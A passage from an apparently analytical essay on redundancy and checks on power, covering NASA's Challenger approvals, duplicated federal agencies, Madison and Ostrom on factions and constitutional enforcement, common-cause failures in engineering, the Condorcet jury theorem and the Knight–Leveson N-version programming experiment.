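The formulas are the same as those for chains and backups, but with the two kinds of error swapped. Designers who add agencies must therefore decide which error they fear more. A child in danger is safer if a teacher, a doctor or a police officer can each call for an investigation without asking the others. Almost everyone would want several people to agree before any of them could fire a nuclear missile. A majority vote of three agencies makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single agency, but it protects far less than unanimity against a mistaken launch. It also works only if all three consider the same question, which separate agencies seldom do.

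Heimann later tested the theory in a book comparing NASA with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. The FDA can harm patients by approving a dangerous drug or by delaying a useful one, and the book pays particular attention to new AIDS therapies, for which delay could be fatal. Patients who might have lived if a good drug had come sooner are much harder to identify than victims of a bad drug, who can sue. An agency that wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to add reviewers who must all agree.

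During the Apollo program of the 1960s, according to Landau and Chisholm, NASA's managers developed rival designs in parallel, repeated tests independently and gave every critical component a backup. An office outside the normal chain of command reviewed every critical decision, including the decision to launch. The program still had failures, such as the 1967 fire that killed three astronauts on the ground, but the agency's director admitted the error and reorganized to correct it.

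For the shuttle, NASA adopted what its officials called "success-oriented management." They cut parallel development and testing to save money. They assembled whole engines before testing the parts, so a faulty part could put an entire engine at risk. At one point, half of a crew was bonding heat-protection tiles to the shuttle while the other half pulled them off, because nobody had tested the tiles for vibration and heat. One manager put the chance of a catastrophic booster failure at 1 in 100,000, or about one in 270 years of daily launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, concluded that the real risk was at least a hundred times greater.

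A launch was supposed to need approval from the contractor, then NASA's field center, then headquarters. Requiring every approval helps prevent unsafe launches but also postpones some safe ones. Postponements were public and embarrassing, and officials resisted them. On the night before *Challenger* flew in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, asked NASA to wait because cold weather might affect the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. A NASA official asked whether they wanted him to launch "next April." The engineers' warning never reached the official who made the final decision. The seals failed the next morning, and seven people died.

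Heimann's distinction implies that more offices with the power to approve a launch would have made the accident more likely. NASA needed more people who could stop a launch and who heard directly from the engineers. The officials at the top of the chain relied on what the field center passed up to them, so their approval added little to the center's. After the accident, NASA created a separate safety office at headquarters. The shuttle did not fly again until September 1988, after so many postponements that Landau and Chisholm took them as a sign that the agency had learned something. But people who depended on the shuttle to launch a satellite could fairly have complained that the postponements were type II errors.

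### Missiles, a dam and three transit systems

Evidence on how backups work in real government is harder to find than calculations of their reliability. Bendor looked for it in cases where American agencies had done the same job side by side, including the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter missiles of the 1950s. Blanken and Lepore use this pair as their example of waste. Bendor judged it more favorably because the rivalry produced two solutions to a problem that neither service knew in advance how to solve. A warhead falling back into the atmosphere gets hot enough to destroy itself, so the whole missile program depended on protecting it. The Air Force used a blunt metal nose cone that absorbed the heat, and the Army developed a coating that carried the heat away as it burned off. The Air Force later adopted the Army's approach for its own long-range missiles.

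By Blanken and Lepore's own classification, the nose cones were a useful kind of redundancy, which they call mission overlap. Different units attempted the same task by different methods, and the government needed only the best result. Blanken and Lepore's charge of waste applies better to the rest of the two missiles. Both used versions of the same engine, for example, so a second missile gave much less protection against an engine flaw. The government could probably have gotten most of the benefit for less money by running two nose-cone projects and one missile project.

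Bendor also discusses a dispute over the Kings River in California. Around 1940, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, an agency that supplied water to western farms, each studied the river and proposed a dam. By law, no owner could receive Bureau water for more than 160 acres. The Corps treated the dam mainly as flood control and had no such rule. President Roosevelt wanted the Bureau to build it, large landowners preferred the Corps, and in 1944 Congress gave the job to the Corps. The rivalry produced two sets of plans and exposed a policy question that a single agency might have settled quietly, but it also gave the landowners a way around the acreage limit. When any one of several agencies can approve a request, an applicant will look for the least strict one.

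In a third study, Bendor compared public transit in three metropolitan areas. In Washington, one authority ran both the trains and the buses, and as its rail lines opened, it turned many bus routes into feeders for the stations. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a separate agency kept running buses across the Bay Bridge after trains began using a tunnel under the bay. When a fire closed the tunnel in January 1979, commuters could still cross on these buses, which duplicated the train service on almost every other day.

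In Minneapolis-St. Paul, two agencies competed over transit plans. The regional transit commission wanted to build a new rail system and the regional planning council argued for buses, so state legislators heard each plan criticized by the agency with the most reason to find its flaws. The region built no rail line at the time, and the rivalry cannot show whether that was a wise saving or a type II error. The three regions also differ in size, geography and federal support, so comparing them cannot show how much difference redundancy made. They do show that overlap can help in different ways. Parallel bus routes keep people moving when the trains stop, and parallel planning offices help legislators notice a weak argument before they spend the money.

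Congress has sometimes paid for redundancy and then changed its mind. Doran notes that Congress authorized two manufacturers to produce rival engines for the F-35 fighter, so that one engine's failure would not ground the fleet. In 2011 the House voted to end funding for one of them, mainly because of the cost. A spare engine program costs money every year but is useful only if the main engine fails.

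### When other agencies share the task

In Landau's arithmetic, *p* stays at 0.10 no matter how many offices share the job. But unlike an aircraft's rudder, the people who run an agency may work less hard when others share the job. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political principal, such as Congress, that decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies then choose their own policies or levels of effort, and their goals may differ from the principal's.

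A simplified example shows how this can undo the benefit of backups. Suppose that solving a problem is worth 10 to an agency, whichever agency solves it, that trying costs 5, and that an agency that tries succeeds nine times in ten. An agency working alone will try, because 0.9 × 10 = 9 is more than 5. If two such agencies share the task and one is already trying, the other can raise the chance of success only from 0.90 to 0.99. That is worth 0.9, which is less than 5, so the second agency does nothing, and Congress has paid for two agencies but gets the reliability of one. If neither agency knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each tries about half the time, and the problem goes unsolved 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for one agency alone.

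The example also helps explain part of Ting's finding, reported by Doran, that redundancy improves reliability only when effort is a small burden and each agency's chance of success is moderate. If agencies that try succeed half the time, a second agency's effort raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.75, which gives it much more reason to try. A second effort adds little when success is nearly certain or nearly hopeless.

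Redundancy helps a principal most when agencies' preferences differ from hers, since competition may push them toward what she wants. It helps less if one agency already wants nearly the same thing, because that agency would have done much of the job anyway. Ting also found that a principal may not need a second agency if she can take the task away from the first, because the threat of replacement partly substitutes for a rival without the expense.

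The economist William Niskanen had earlier reached a more favorable conclusion about rivalry. An agency knows what its services cost and the legislature does not, so the agency can obtain a larger budget than the legislature would approve if it knew the costs too. Niskanen argued that competition between agencies would reduce this excess, and that their different methods would protect against the catastrophic failure of any one of them. Gary Miller and Terry Moe revised his model to give agencies less power and still found competition beneficial. But both models concern the price a legislature pays, whereas Ting's concerns whether anyone does the work. Two agencies competing for a budget may well underbid each other and then each wait for the other to act.

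The same thing can happen in a chain. Law & Liberty's *How Separation-of-Power Systems Can Disrupt, Rather than Preserve, the Status Quo* draws on the nineteenth-century legal scholar James Bradley Thayer to argue that courts can make legislators careless, because legislators who expect judges to strike down a bad law have less reason to avoid passing one. If that is right, judicial review prevents fewer bad laws than the table above suggests, because each house screens bills less carefully than it would without the court behind it. The size of the effect is unclear, since legislators may also want to avoid the embarrassment of losing in court.

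Overlapping agencies can also impose costs on the people who deal with them, which a government will miss if it counts only its own spending. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Chinese projects in which private contractors work for public bodies. They found that more redundancy among the agencies was associated with higher compliance costs for the contractors, though the relationship was not linear.

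### Where federal duplication comes from

Landau argued that legislators might rationally choose redundancy for the sake of reliability. Doran assumed that Congress ordinarily does not weigh the merits of redundancy, and he looked for the cause of duplication in how Congress is organized. He attributes much of the overlap to congressional committees, which draft bills on particular subjects and whose subjects overlap. The political scientist David King counted more than 100 committees and subcommittees that claimed some authority over defense and veterans' affairs in 1994, and 90 that claimed some over the Environmental Protection Agency.

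A congressional committee gains influence by creating programs to oversee. In the House, the education committee can establish college scholarships run by the Department of Education. The tax committee can create a tax credit for college costs, the agriculture committee can support students at agricultural colleges, and the science committee can fund scholarships through the National Science Foundation. Each program helps its sponsors win votes or prestige, but committees get no reward for coordinating their programs with one another.

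Other members could in principle remove the overlap when a bill reaches the full chamber. Doran mainly adds to earlier accounts by explaining why they seldom do. Members usually defer to a committee's expertise, and they know that anyone who attacks another's program invites an attack on their own. House leaders often bring bills to a vote under rules that forbid most amendments. If an amendment passes anyway, committee members can remove it in the conference that reconciles the House and Senate versions, because they usually dominate that conference. These powers also help a single committee add a program that duplicates one of its own.

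Duplication of this kind causes problems beyond the expense of extra offices. Committees can trade favors by letting one another reward their preferred constituents, so several programs may exist mainly because several groups wanted a share. In 2011, overlapping spending and tax subsidies for ethanol, a fuel made largely from corn, cost $5.7 billion. Programs can also undermine each other. The law professor Daniel Shaviro showed that when several kinds of aid to poor families shrink as income rises, their combined effect can be irrational, since a family that gets a raise may lose much of it in reduced aid.

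Doran does not claim that committees explain all federal duplication. The committee system also has a benefit that Landau would recognize, because members who specialize learn more about their subject and rival committees give Congress rival proposals to compare. Doran therefore prefers a reform that keeps overlapping jurisdictions but weakens the committees' power to protect their bills. Several committees could design programs for the same problem, and the full chamber could choose among them or combine them. This would preserve the competition between plans that Landau wanted but lose some of the backup that comes from running several programs at once.

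A program can work as a backup even if it was created for another reason. A tax credit that a committee created to enlarge its territory may still help a student whom a grant program missed. But when duplication is accidental, nobody is responsible for making sure that one program can fail without the others. When the Education Department's new application form for student aid broke down in early 2024, both federal grants and loans were delayed because students had to use the same form for both. Families could still claim the tax credit on their tax returns.

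## How does multiplying factions prevent domination?

Landau's spare agencies protect people from mistakes, but James Madison wanted to protect them from deliberate harm by a majority, as when debtors outnumber their creditors and vote to cancel what they owe. A backup agency does little to stop such a majority, which can elect the heads of both agencies.

Madison set out his remedy in *The Federalist 10*, published in November 1787. He defined a faction as a group, whether a majority or a minority, whose aim is opposed to other people's rights or to the common good. Farmers who campaign for a road are not a faction by this definition unless, for example, they want to build it across a neighbor's land without paying him. Identifying a faction therefore requires a judgment about people's rights or the common good.

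### A republic too varied to unite

Madison considered two ways of removing the causes of faction. A government could abolish liberty, which he thought as foolish as abolishing air to prevent fires, or it could give all citizens the same opinions, passions and interests, which he thought impossible. People reason imperfectly and reach different conclusions, and self-interest affects what they conclude. They also differ in their ability to acquire property, and Madison saw the unequal distribution of property as the most common and durable source of faction. He spent little time on whether uniform opinion would be bad, because he was sure free people would never have it.

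Madison therefore sought to control the effects of faction. A minority faction can obstruct the government, but the majority can vote it down. A majority faction is more dangerous because it wins under the ordinary rules and then judges its own case. When it sets taxes, Madison wrote, every shilling it adds to the smaller group's burden is a shilling it saves. He did not want to rely on wise statesmen to settle such conflicts fairly, since they "will not always be at the helm."

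Madison's remedy for domination by a majority was a large republic. A small society has few distinct interests, so one of them will often be shared by a majority, whose members live close enough together to make plans. In a large republic, a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing others. Even if it does, its members have more trouble discovering their numbers and acting together. People with a dishonorable aim also trust each other less as their number grows. Popular demand for paper money might therefore spread through one state but not the whole union.

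This argument requires factions to form their views independently. Suppose a country consists of three interest groups of equal size, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of favoring some unjust law. The chance that most of them favor it is about 22 percent. With nine groups, that chance falls to about 10 percent, and with 25 it is under 2 percent. But if a single false rumor would persuade every group, and it has a 30 percent chance of spreading, the chance that most favor the law stays at 30 percent however many groups there are. New territory also adds less variety than it seems to, since debtors live in every state. And factions found it hard to act together in 1787 partly because letters traveled by horse and ship.

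Madison also expected representation to help, by passing the public's views through a small body of chosen citizens. A large republic has more good candidates for each seat, and he thought dishonest campaign tricks would work less well on more voters. He conceded that corrupt men might still win office and betray their voters, and that representatives with too many voters would know too little about local conditions.

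Madison's argument for multiplying factions fits awkwardly with the Ostroms' praise of small governments. A suburb whose residents want the same things from their police is the kind of place where he expected a majority to mistreat the few who differ. His example was Rhode Island, which he thought would be so oppressive on its own that its people would soon beg for an outside ruler. He wanted Congress to have a veto over state laws. Chafetz (2011), in *Multiplicity in Federalism and the Separation of Powers*, recounts that the Constitutional Convention rejected this proposal in July 1787, after one delegate warned that it could "enslave the States." The delegates instead made federal law supreme and left judges to apply it.

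### Officials who defend their offices

Variety in society protects one part of the people from another. It does not protect the people from their rulers, and for that Madison relied on the structure of government. He described it in *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788. (Hamilton also claimed to have written the essay, but internal evidence suggests that Madison did.)

Madison wanted each department to have "a will of its own," so he thought its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. Applied strictly, this rule would require the people to choose every legislator, executive and judge through entirely separate channels. Madison made an exception for judges, because the job needs special qualifications and because a judge with permanent tenure soon stops feeling dependent on whoever made the appointment. He was stricter about pay, because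 he thought that if the legislature could set a president's or a judge's salary at will, their independence in everything else would exist only in name.

Appointing officials separately does not by itself give them a reason to resist one another, so Madison also wanted to give each of them the constitutional means and a personal motive to do so. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A president who wants to be powerful will veto a bill that takes power from the presidency, and the public benefits whether or not he cares about the Constitution. Because the legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, Madison wanted to divide it into two houses that are elected in different ways and act on different principles.

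Federalism adds what Madison called a double security. The people divide power between the national government and the states, and each divides its share among departments. Hamilton wrote in another *Federalist* essay, which Chafetz quotes, that each level of government will be ready to resist the other's abuses, and that the people can decide the contest by supporting one side. Chafetz points out that this requires the two levels to be roughly equal in strength, or the people's support would not change the result. The boundary between them must also be somewhat uncertain, because a fully settled boundary would leave nothing to contest.

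### Who enforces a constitution?

A constitution limits the people who run the government, but those same people enforce the law. Ostrom, drawing on Rousseau, compared this to expecting a man to enforce a contract he has made with himself. Hobbes thought the problem had no solution, and the nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin concluded from it that constitutional law is only a kind of morality.

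Ostrom accepted their reasoning for a state with a single center but denied that a state must have one. Suppose a sheriff jails a newspaper editor for criticizing him. The editor can go to a state judge whose job does not depend on the sheriff. If that judge is the sheriff's friend, the editor can try a federal court, and voters can replace the sheriff. At each stage some official can refuse to cooperate, and no one both has the final say on the rules and is exempt from them. Ostrom wrote that nobody had yet conceived of a system in which one specialized enforcer upholds a constitution, because the enforcer would be above it. Madison had rejected a hereditary ruler for a similar reason. A power independent of society might protect a minority, but it might also side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone.

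Ostrom called divided power necessary but also set other conditions. The government must not be able to amend the constitution on its own. Individuals need rights that they can assert in court against officials, which requires independent judges and lawyers. Some citizens must also be willing to break a law they believe is unconstitutional, and to accept the punishment if the courts disagree.

Britain is an obvious problem even for this claim. Its Parliament can change any law, yet British governments usually respect rights and leave office when they lose elections. Ostrom could correctly answer that habit and public opinion restrain them, rather than enforceable law. But that also suggests citizens can be fairly safe without the kind of constitution he described.

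### The boss who holds every office

Ostrom argued that rulers can escape a constitution's limits without breaking it. He drew on Moisey Ostrogorski, a Russian scholar who studied American party machines around 1900. Ostrogorski observed that once an electorate passes about 100,000 people, appealing to it is so expensive that people who make a business of selecting candidates and running campaigns have the advantage. This is a problem for Madison's expectation that large electorates would make corrupt electioneering harder. The business can cover its costs if the officials it elects use their power to tax, license and hire for its benefit.

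Suppose a boss controls the nominations for mayor, council, sheriff and local judgeships in a city where his party always wins. The mayor can veto the council's ordinances and the judge can release the sheriff's prisoners, but neither does so against the boss's wishes, because he would nominate someone else next time. The offices remain legally separate, but in practice the system is monocentric. A shared AI or its supplier might gain some of the same influence without controlling any nominations.

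The number of offices was only one of Ostrom's reasons why no boss had dominated the whole United States. The offices also have different electorates, terms and voting rules, so the supporters who gave a boss the House of Representatives might not give him the Senate, and he would need yet another coalition to override a presidential veto. If election laws are honest and rivals can run, they have a chance to defeat a boss who goes too far. William Tweed, whose machine ran New York City around 1870, had allies in the mayor's office, the governor's office and the courts. After newspapers exposed his thefts, his candidates lost, prosecutors convicted him, and he died in jail.

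Ostrom acknowledged that limited political machines had caused a lot of corruption, but argued that reform remained possible because some offices always lay outside a machine's control. He therefore opposed the political scientists who wanted disciplined national parties on the British model, since such parties would make it easier for one coalition to take every office.

This reassurance applies to the country as a whole, not to every place in it. For much of the twentieth century, a single party controlled the legislatures, sheriffs and most of the courts across the American South, and it kept most Black citizens from voting. Federal courts and Congress eventually ended this, as Ostrom's theory would predict. But southern senators had delayed civil rights laws for decades, and the Senate is one of the separate bodies that make a national political machine hard to build.

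The Soviet Union went much further than any American boss. In his 1991 book, Ostrom noted that its name promised a union of republics governed by councils (the meaning of "soviet"), but Communist Party leaders ran it as an autocracy. Lenin insisted on secrecy and strict party discipline, and thought the whole country could be run like the German postal service. Less extreme governments can also weaken independent centers without abolishing them. According to *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026), states and provinces are unlikely to resist a national leader when they depend on the national government for money, when their courts are captured or centralized, or when the national government controls their elections and boundaries. Federalism can then become a "transmission belt" for the leader's policies. Dependence on national money is a larger version of the problem Madison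 warned about with salaries.

### Dahl against Madison

The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that Madison's reasoning held even where no one had captured the offices. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), he restated Madison's central idea as the hypothesis that any individual or group facing no external checks will tyrannize over others. An external check is a reward or penalty that comes from someone else, and tyranny is a severe deprivation of a natural right.

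Stated this way, the theory has a gap, because people disagree about which rights are natural. Madison listed the abolition of debts and the equal division of property among the "wicked" projects that a large republic would prevent. A debtor might have called those projects just, and a large republic would have obstructed them even if he were right. Making majorities hard to assemble hinders those that want to end oppression as well as those that want to oppress. Southern Black citizens waited a long time for the national majority they needed to pass the civil rights laws.

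According to the reading notes on adambrown.info, Dahl also argued that a large country can still produce a stable majority, and that Madison's institutional checks cannot stop a majority from acting. He thought Americans had given the Constitution credit that belonged to social checks and balances. His criticism of size is logically correct, but Madison claimed only that a large country makes an oppressive majority less probable. His criticism of the institutions partly supports *Federalist 10*, where Madison relied on the variety of society. One commentary, *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, argues that Dahl's own theory shares Madison's aim, since it uses competition to keep anyone from imposing their will on everyone else. If Dahl is right that society provides most of the restraint on majorities, a loss of variety among citizens matters more than a change in the powers of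 Congress.

### Party loyalty

Madison assumed that members of Congress would defend Congress. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes disputed this in a 2006 article, *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, arguing that legislators care more about their party than about their branch. When one party holds both Congress and the presidency, as it has more often than not since 1832, Congress has little reason to resist the president. The Law School Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* reported that they expected little help from courts either, because judges tend to approve what a president does when Congress has authorized or silently accepted it. Strong judicial review may therefore be available "only when least necessary." In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court relied on a 2001 act of Congress to uphold military detentions.

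New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* supports the thesis with history. Congress investigated Watergate, abuses by the intelligence agencies and the Iran-Contra affair when Democrats controlled it and a Republican was president. Republican Congresses impeached Andrew Johnson and Bill Clinton, and a Democratic House later impeached Donald Trump twice. But a president's own party can also resist him. In 1937, Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate, yet it rejected Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court. The law professor Cass Sunstein thought that Levinson and Pildes might be overstating their case in places, and mentioned Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who had tried, with little success, to protect Congress's powers under a Republican president.

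Party competition is a weaker check than the one Madison described. *Separation of Powers?* (2021), a post on The Constitutionalist, discusses "situational constitutionalists," legislators who object to a president's use of power only when the president belongs to the other party. Nobody then defends Congress consistently, so each president can inherit powers that the last one's party refused to challenge. Madison also hoped that distance would make it hard for a majority faction to organize, but a national party helps people who live thousands of miles apart learn how many they are and gives them a candidate and a date on which to act. If there are only two parties, one of them will usually have a majority.

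Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, replied that scholars who emphasize the fight between the parties overlook the fights inside them. Outsiders can enter American parties and challenge their leaders, so a party that controls every branch may still contain groups that check each other, as Roosevelt's Democrats did. These divisions restore some of Madison's variety of factions and strengthen Congress as a check on a president from the same party. But divisions among a president's opponents weaken that check. Elinson pointed out in a 2020 post, *party divisions and separation of powers*, that disagreements among House Democrats delayed the first impeachment inquiry against Trump by many months and limited the charges.

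Levinson and Pildes proposed giving the minority party some investigative tools so that it could act as a check when one party controls the whole government. This is close to Madison's method, because it gives the means of resistance to the people who already have the motive.

### Imperfect safeguards

In *The Robust Federation*, the political scientist Jenna Bednar gave the critics a different reply. She agreed that a constitution's division of powers has no effect if governments have no incentive to respect it, and that every safeguard has faults. Governments in a federation are always tempted to benefit from the union while letting others make the sacrifices. The natural punishment is retaliation by the other governments, but it is too harmful to use against minor offenses.

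Suppose a state charges an excessive inspection fee on its neighbors' fruit. The neighbors will put up with the fee if a trade war would cost them more, and voters are unlikely to notice it, but a court can strike it down with little disruption. If a president openly defies the courts, though, judges have no troops to enforce their rulings, so the remedy has to come from Congress or the voters. In Bednar's theory, courts, parties and the people complement one another in roughly this way, because they cover different offenses, punish with different severity and fail under different circumstances.

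Bednar's chapter on redundancy distinguishes two causes of a safeguard's errors, a false impression of what a government has done and a wrong threshold for punishing it. A court that never acts leaves the union open to abuse, while one that punishes every minor violation makes members wonder whether they would be better off leaving. Adding safeguards corrects only for too little punishment and can make excessive punishment worse. Heimann found the same problem in NASA's approvals, but Bednar's safeguards do not form a simple chain, since each can impose its own penalty without the others' consent.

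Bednar's account explains how a system can survive a partisan Congress or a timid court, but not how it could survive if all its safeguards failed for the same reason. In a newspaper article during the 2020 pandemic, when Trump was firing inspectors general and threatening to adjourn Congress, Bednar warned that the safeguards might "simultaneously fail" if the public were apathetic or ill-informed. An ill-informed public can disable several safeguards at once by electing the wrong legislators, rewarding the wrong party and ignoring a warning from the courts. She found some hope in the governors, who had responded decisively to the pandemic.

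Party loyalty limits that hope too. *Federalism and Polarization* summarizes a paper in which Bednar argued that polarization reduces the variety of interests and information in a political system, and that federalism preserves some of it by letting states express different interests from the nation's. States still differ, but increasingly by party, and on most questions about a president's power they now act more like two blocs than 50 separate governments. Texas, under Republican leaders, sued the Obama administration more than 40 times, and California, under Democrats, sued the first Trump administration more than 100 times.

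## When do separate agencies fail together?

If fifty states judge a president as two blocs, the country gets far fewer than fifty separate judgments. Landau's arithmetic likewise holds only if nothing can stop all the backups at once. Engineers call the failure of several units from a shared cause a common-cause failure, and have calculated how much protection remains when such failures are possible.

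In 1983, an Eastern Air Lines jet carrying 172 people from Miami to the Bahamas lost all three engines. O'Connor, in *The Danger of Common Cause Failure*, traces the loss to missing O-ring seals, which let the oil leak out. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that the same maintenance workers had checked all three engines and left the seals off each one. The crew restarted one engine in time to land.

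Organizations can fail in a similar way. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American nuclear power plants to increase security. Each plant had its own guards, but all the plants needed more at the same time. Bunn (2004) describes the likely effects in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Plants competing for the same recruits may check their backgrounds less carefully and train them for less time, and guards who work longer hours get tired. Bunn cites interviews and other evidence that this was happening at some plants. A single order meant to make every plant safer could therefore weaken several guard forces at once.

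*Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability* (Jones 2012) distinguishes two kinds of shared cause. In a common event failure, one outside event hits every unit, as when volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean in 1982. In a common mode failure, every unit has the same flaw. When the first Ariane 5 rocket flew in 1996, its guidance computer produced a number too big for it to handle and shut down. Its identical backup did the same, and the rocket broke up. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A spare office in another town would help a city whose three warning offices had all flooded, but it would not help if every office, including the spare, used the same faulty rainfall table.

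### How much a shared cause costs

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each unit's failures comes from causes that strike every unit at once, and the rest come from causes that affect one unit alone. If each unit fails with probability *p*, the shared cause strikes with probability β*p*, and each unit fails separately with probability (1 − β)*p*. All *n* units fail together if the shared cause strikes or if each fails separately, so the chance of losing them all is about β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*.

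Suppose three offices can each issue a flood warning alone, each fails with probability *p* = 0.10, and a tenth of each office's failures come from a shared cause, such as a loss of city power. The shared cause stops all three with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. All three fail separately with probability 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.0007. Residents therefore get no warning about 11 times in 1,000, compared with once in 1,000 if the failures were independent.

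| Number of offices | Chance of no warning, no shared causes | Chance of no warning, β = 0.10 | Chance of no warning, β = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 2 | 0.0100 | 0.0181 | 0.0525 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0107 | 0.0501 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0500 |
| 10 | almost zero | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |

Adding offices shrinks only the second part of the formula, so the result cannot fall below β*p*, which is 0.01 in the third column and 0.05 in the fourth. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (2025), by NASA engineer Harry Jones, restates this limit. Jones wrote that common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures, and that if they are significant and failures are fairly rare, adding more than two or three identical units usually gains little.

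Shared causes can account for only a tenth of single-unit failures and still cause most failures of the whole system, because a backup usually takes over when one unit fails alone. In the three-office example, the shared cause accounts for 0.0100 of the 0.0107 chance that residents get no warning, or about 93 percent. O’Connor cites studies that attribute between 20 and 80 percent of the unavailability of nuclear reactors' safety systems to common causes.

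If a city with three offices opened seven more, the chance of total failure would fall only from 0.0107 to 0.0100. Halving β instead, perhaps by giving one office its own generator, would cut it to 0.0059. Jones recommends remedies of this kind, including using different technologies from different manufacturers, separating units physically, and not sharing power or control.

The model is crude, since a real shared cause may stop two offices but not the third. Engineers also have to estimate β from records of past failures. Airlines have many engine failures to count, but a city may have only a few missed flood warnings. Butler and Finelli found in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

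Still, backups never reduce reliability in this model. Even if every failure had a shared cause, three offices would do no worse than one. Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, objected to influential articles arguing that redundancy "backfires" through common causes. They argued that its value depends on how often failures share a cause, how many units there already are, and what another would cost. If a missed warning costs $100 million and a second office costs $5 million, the second office is worth adding when failures are independent. When half of all failures are shared, it saves only $4.75 million on average, slightly less than it costs.

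### How many independent judges?

Backups are useful when one success is enough. When officials vote or pool their estimates, shared errors make their agreement weaker evidence. If three judges each err one time in ten, the majority errs 2.8 percent of the time when their errors are independent, and about 3.3 percent when all three share a tenth of their errors. The increase is small, but adding judges who share those errors can never bring the rate below 1 percent.

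A more general measure uses ρ (rho), the correlation between judges' errors. The correlation is 0 when one judge's error gives no information about another's, and 1 when their errors are identical. If *n* equally accurate judges have an average correlation of ρ, their effective number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), meaning that their average estimate is as accurate as that of this many independent judges. The formula comes from the variance of the average estimate, which measures how far it tends to fall from the truth. When errors are independent, this variance is inversely proportional to the number of judges. Correlation makes it 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times as large, which has the same effect as dividing the number of judges by that factor.

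Suppose nine city engineers estimate the heaviest hour of rain that a storm drain must handle, and each is typically off by 10 millimeters. If their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 3.3 millimeters. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.25, because some of them learned from the same textbook, the nine are equivalent to only 9/(1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3 independent engineers, and their average is typically off by 5.8 millimeters. A hundred such engineers would be equivalent to 3.9 independent ones, and no group with that correlation can exceed 1/ρ = 4. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones.

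The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to votes, because a vote's result also depends on how the errors cluster. It works well for votes if all the correlation comes from a single cause that misleads everyone. In that case, nine judges who each err one time in ten, with a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, reach a wrong majority about 2.7 percent of the time. Three independent judges would do so at almost the same rate, and nine independent judges less than 0.1 percent of the time.

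The idea that many judges outperform one goes back to the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of them correct. If each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their judgments are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

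A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not guarantee that their votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that jurors hear the same witnesses, share concepts and methods of reasoning, and may sit in the same overheated room. If a witness lies convincingly, jurors who never speak to one another can all make the same mistake.

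Theorists have tried to preserve the independence condition by considering only trials with the same common causes. Among trials with the same convincing liar, for example, one juror's error no longer helps predict another's. But then the competence condition fails, because in those trials most jurors are more likely to be wrong than right. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

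Suppose the evidence is misleading in one trial in ten. Each juror is right 40 percent of the time in those trials and 70 percent of the time in the others. A huge jury would almost certainly decide the misleading trials wrongly and the others correctly, so it would be right about 90 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a single juror. More jurors still help overall, but no jury can be infallible, and a larger jury does worse than a small one when the evidence is misleading.

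### The software experiment

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed applying an idea similar to Condorcet's theorem to computer programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of one program from the same requirements, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority's answer. Supporters assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Some argued that each version could therefore be less reliable than a program running alone would need to be, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

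In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same document and agreed not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same mistakes everywhere. The researchers then ran every program on the same million cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

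Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that independent programs would have failed together on about 127 cases, a tenth of the observed number. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of this size.

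About half of the faults involved two or more versions. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees. Every shared fault in the early analysis appeared at both universities, so contact between students can hardly explain the result.

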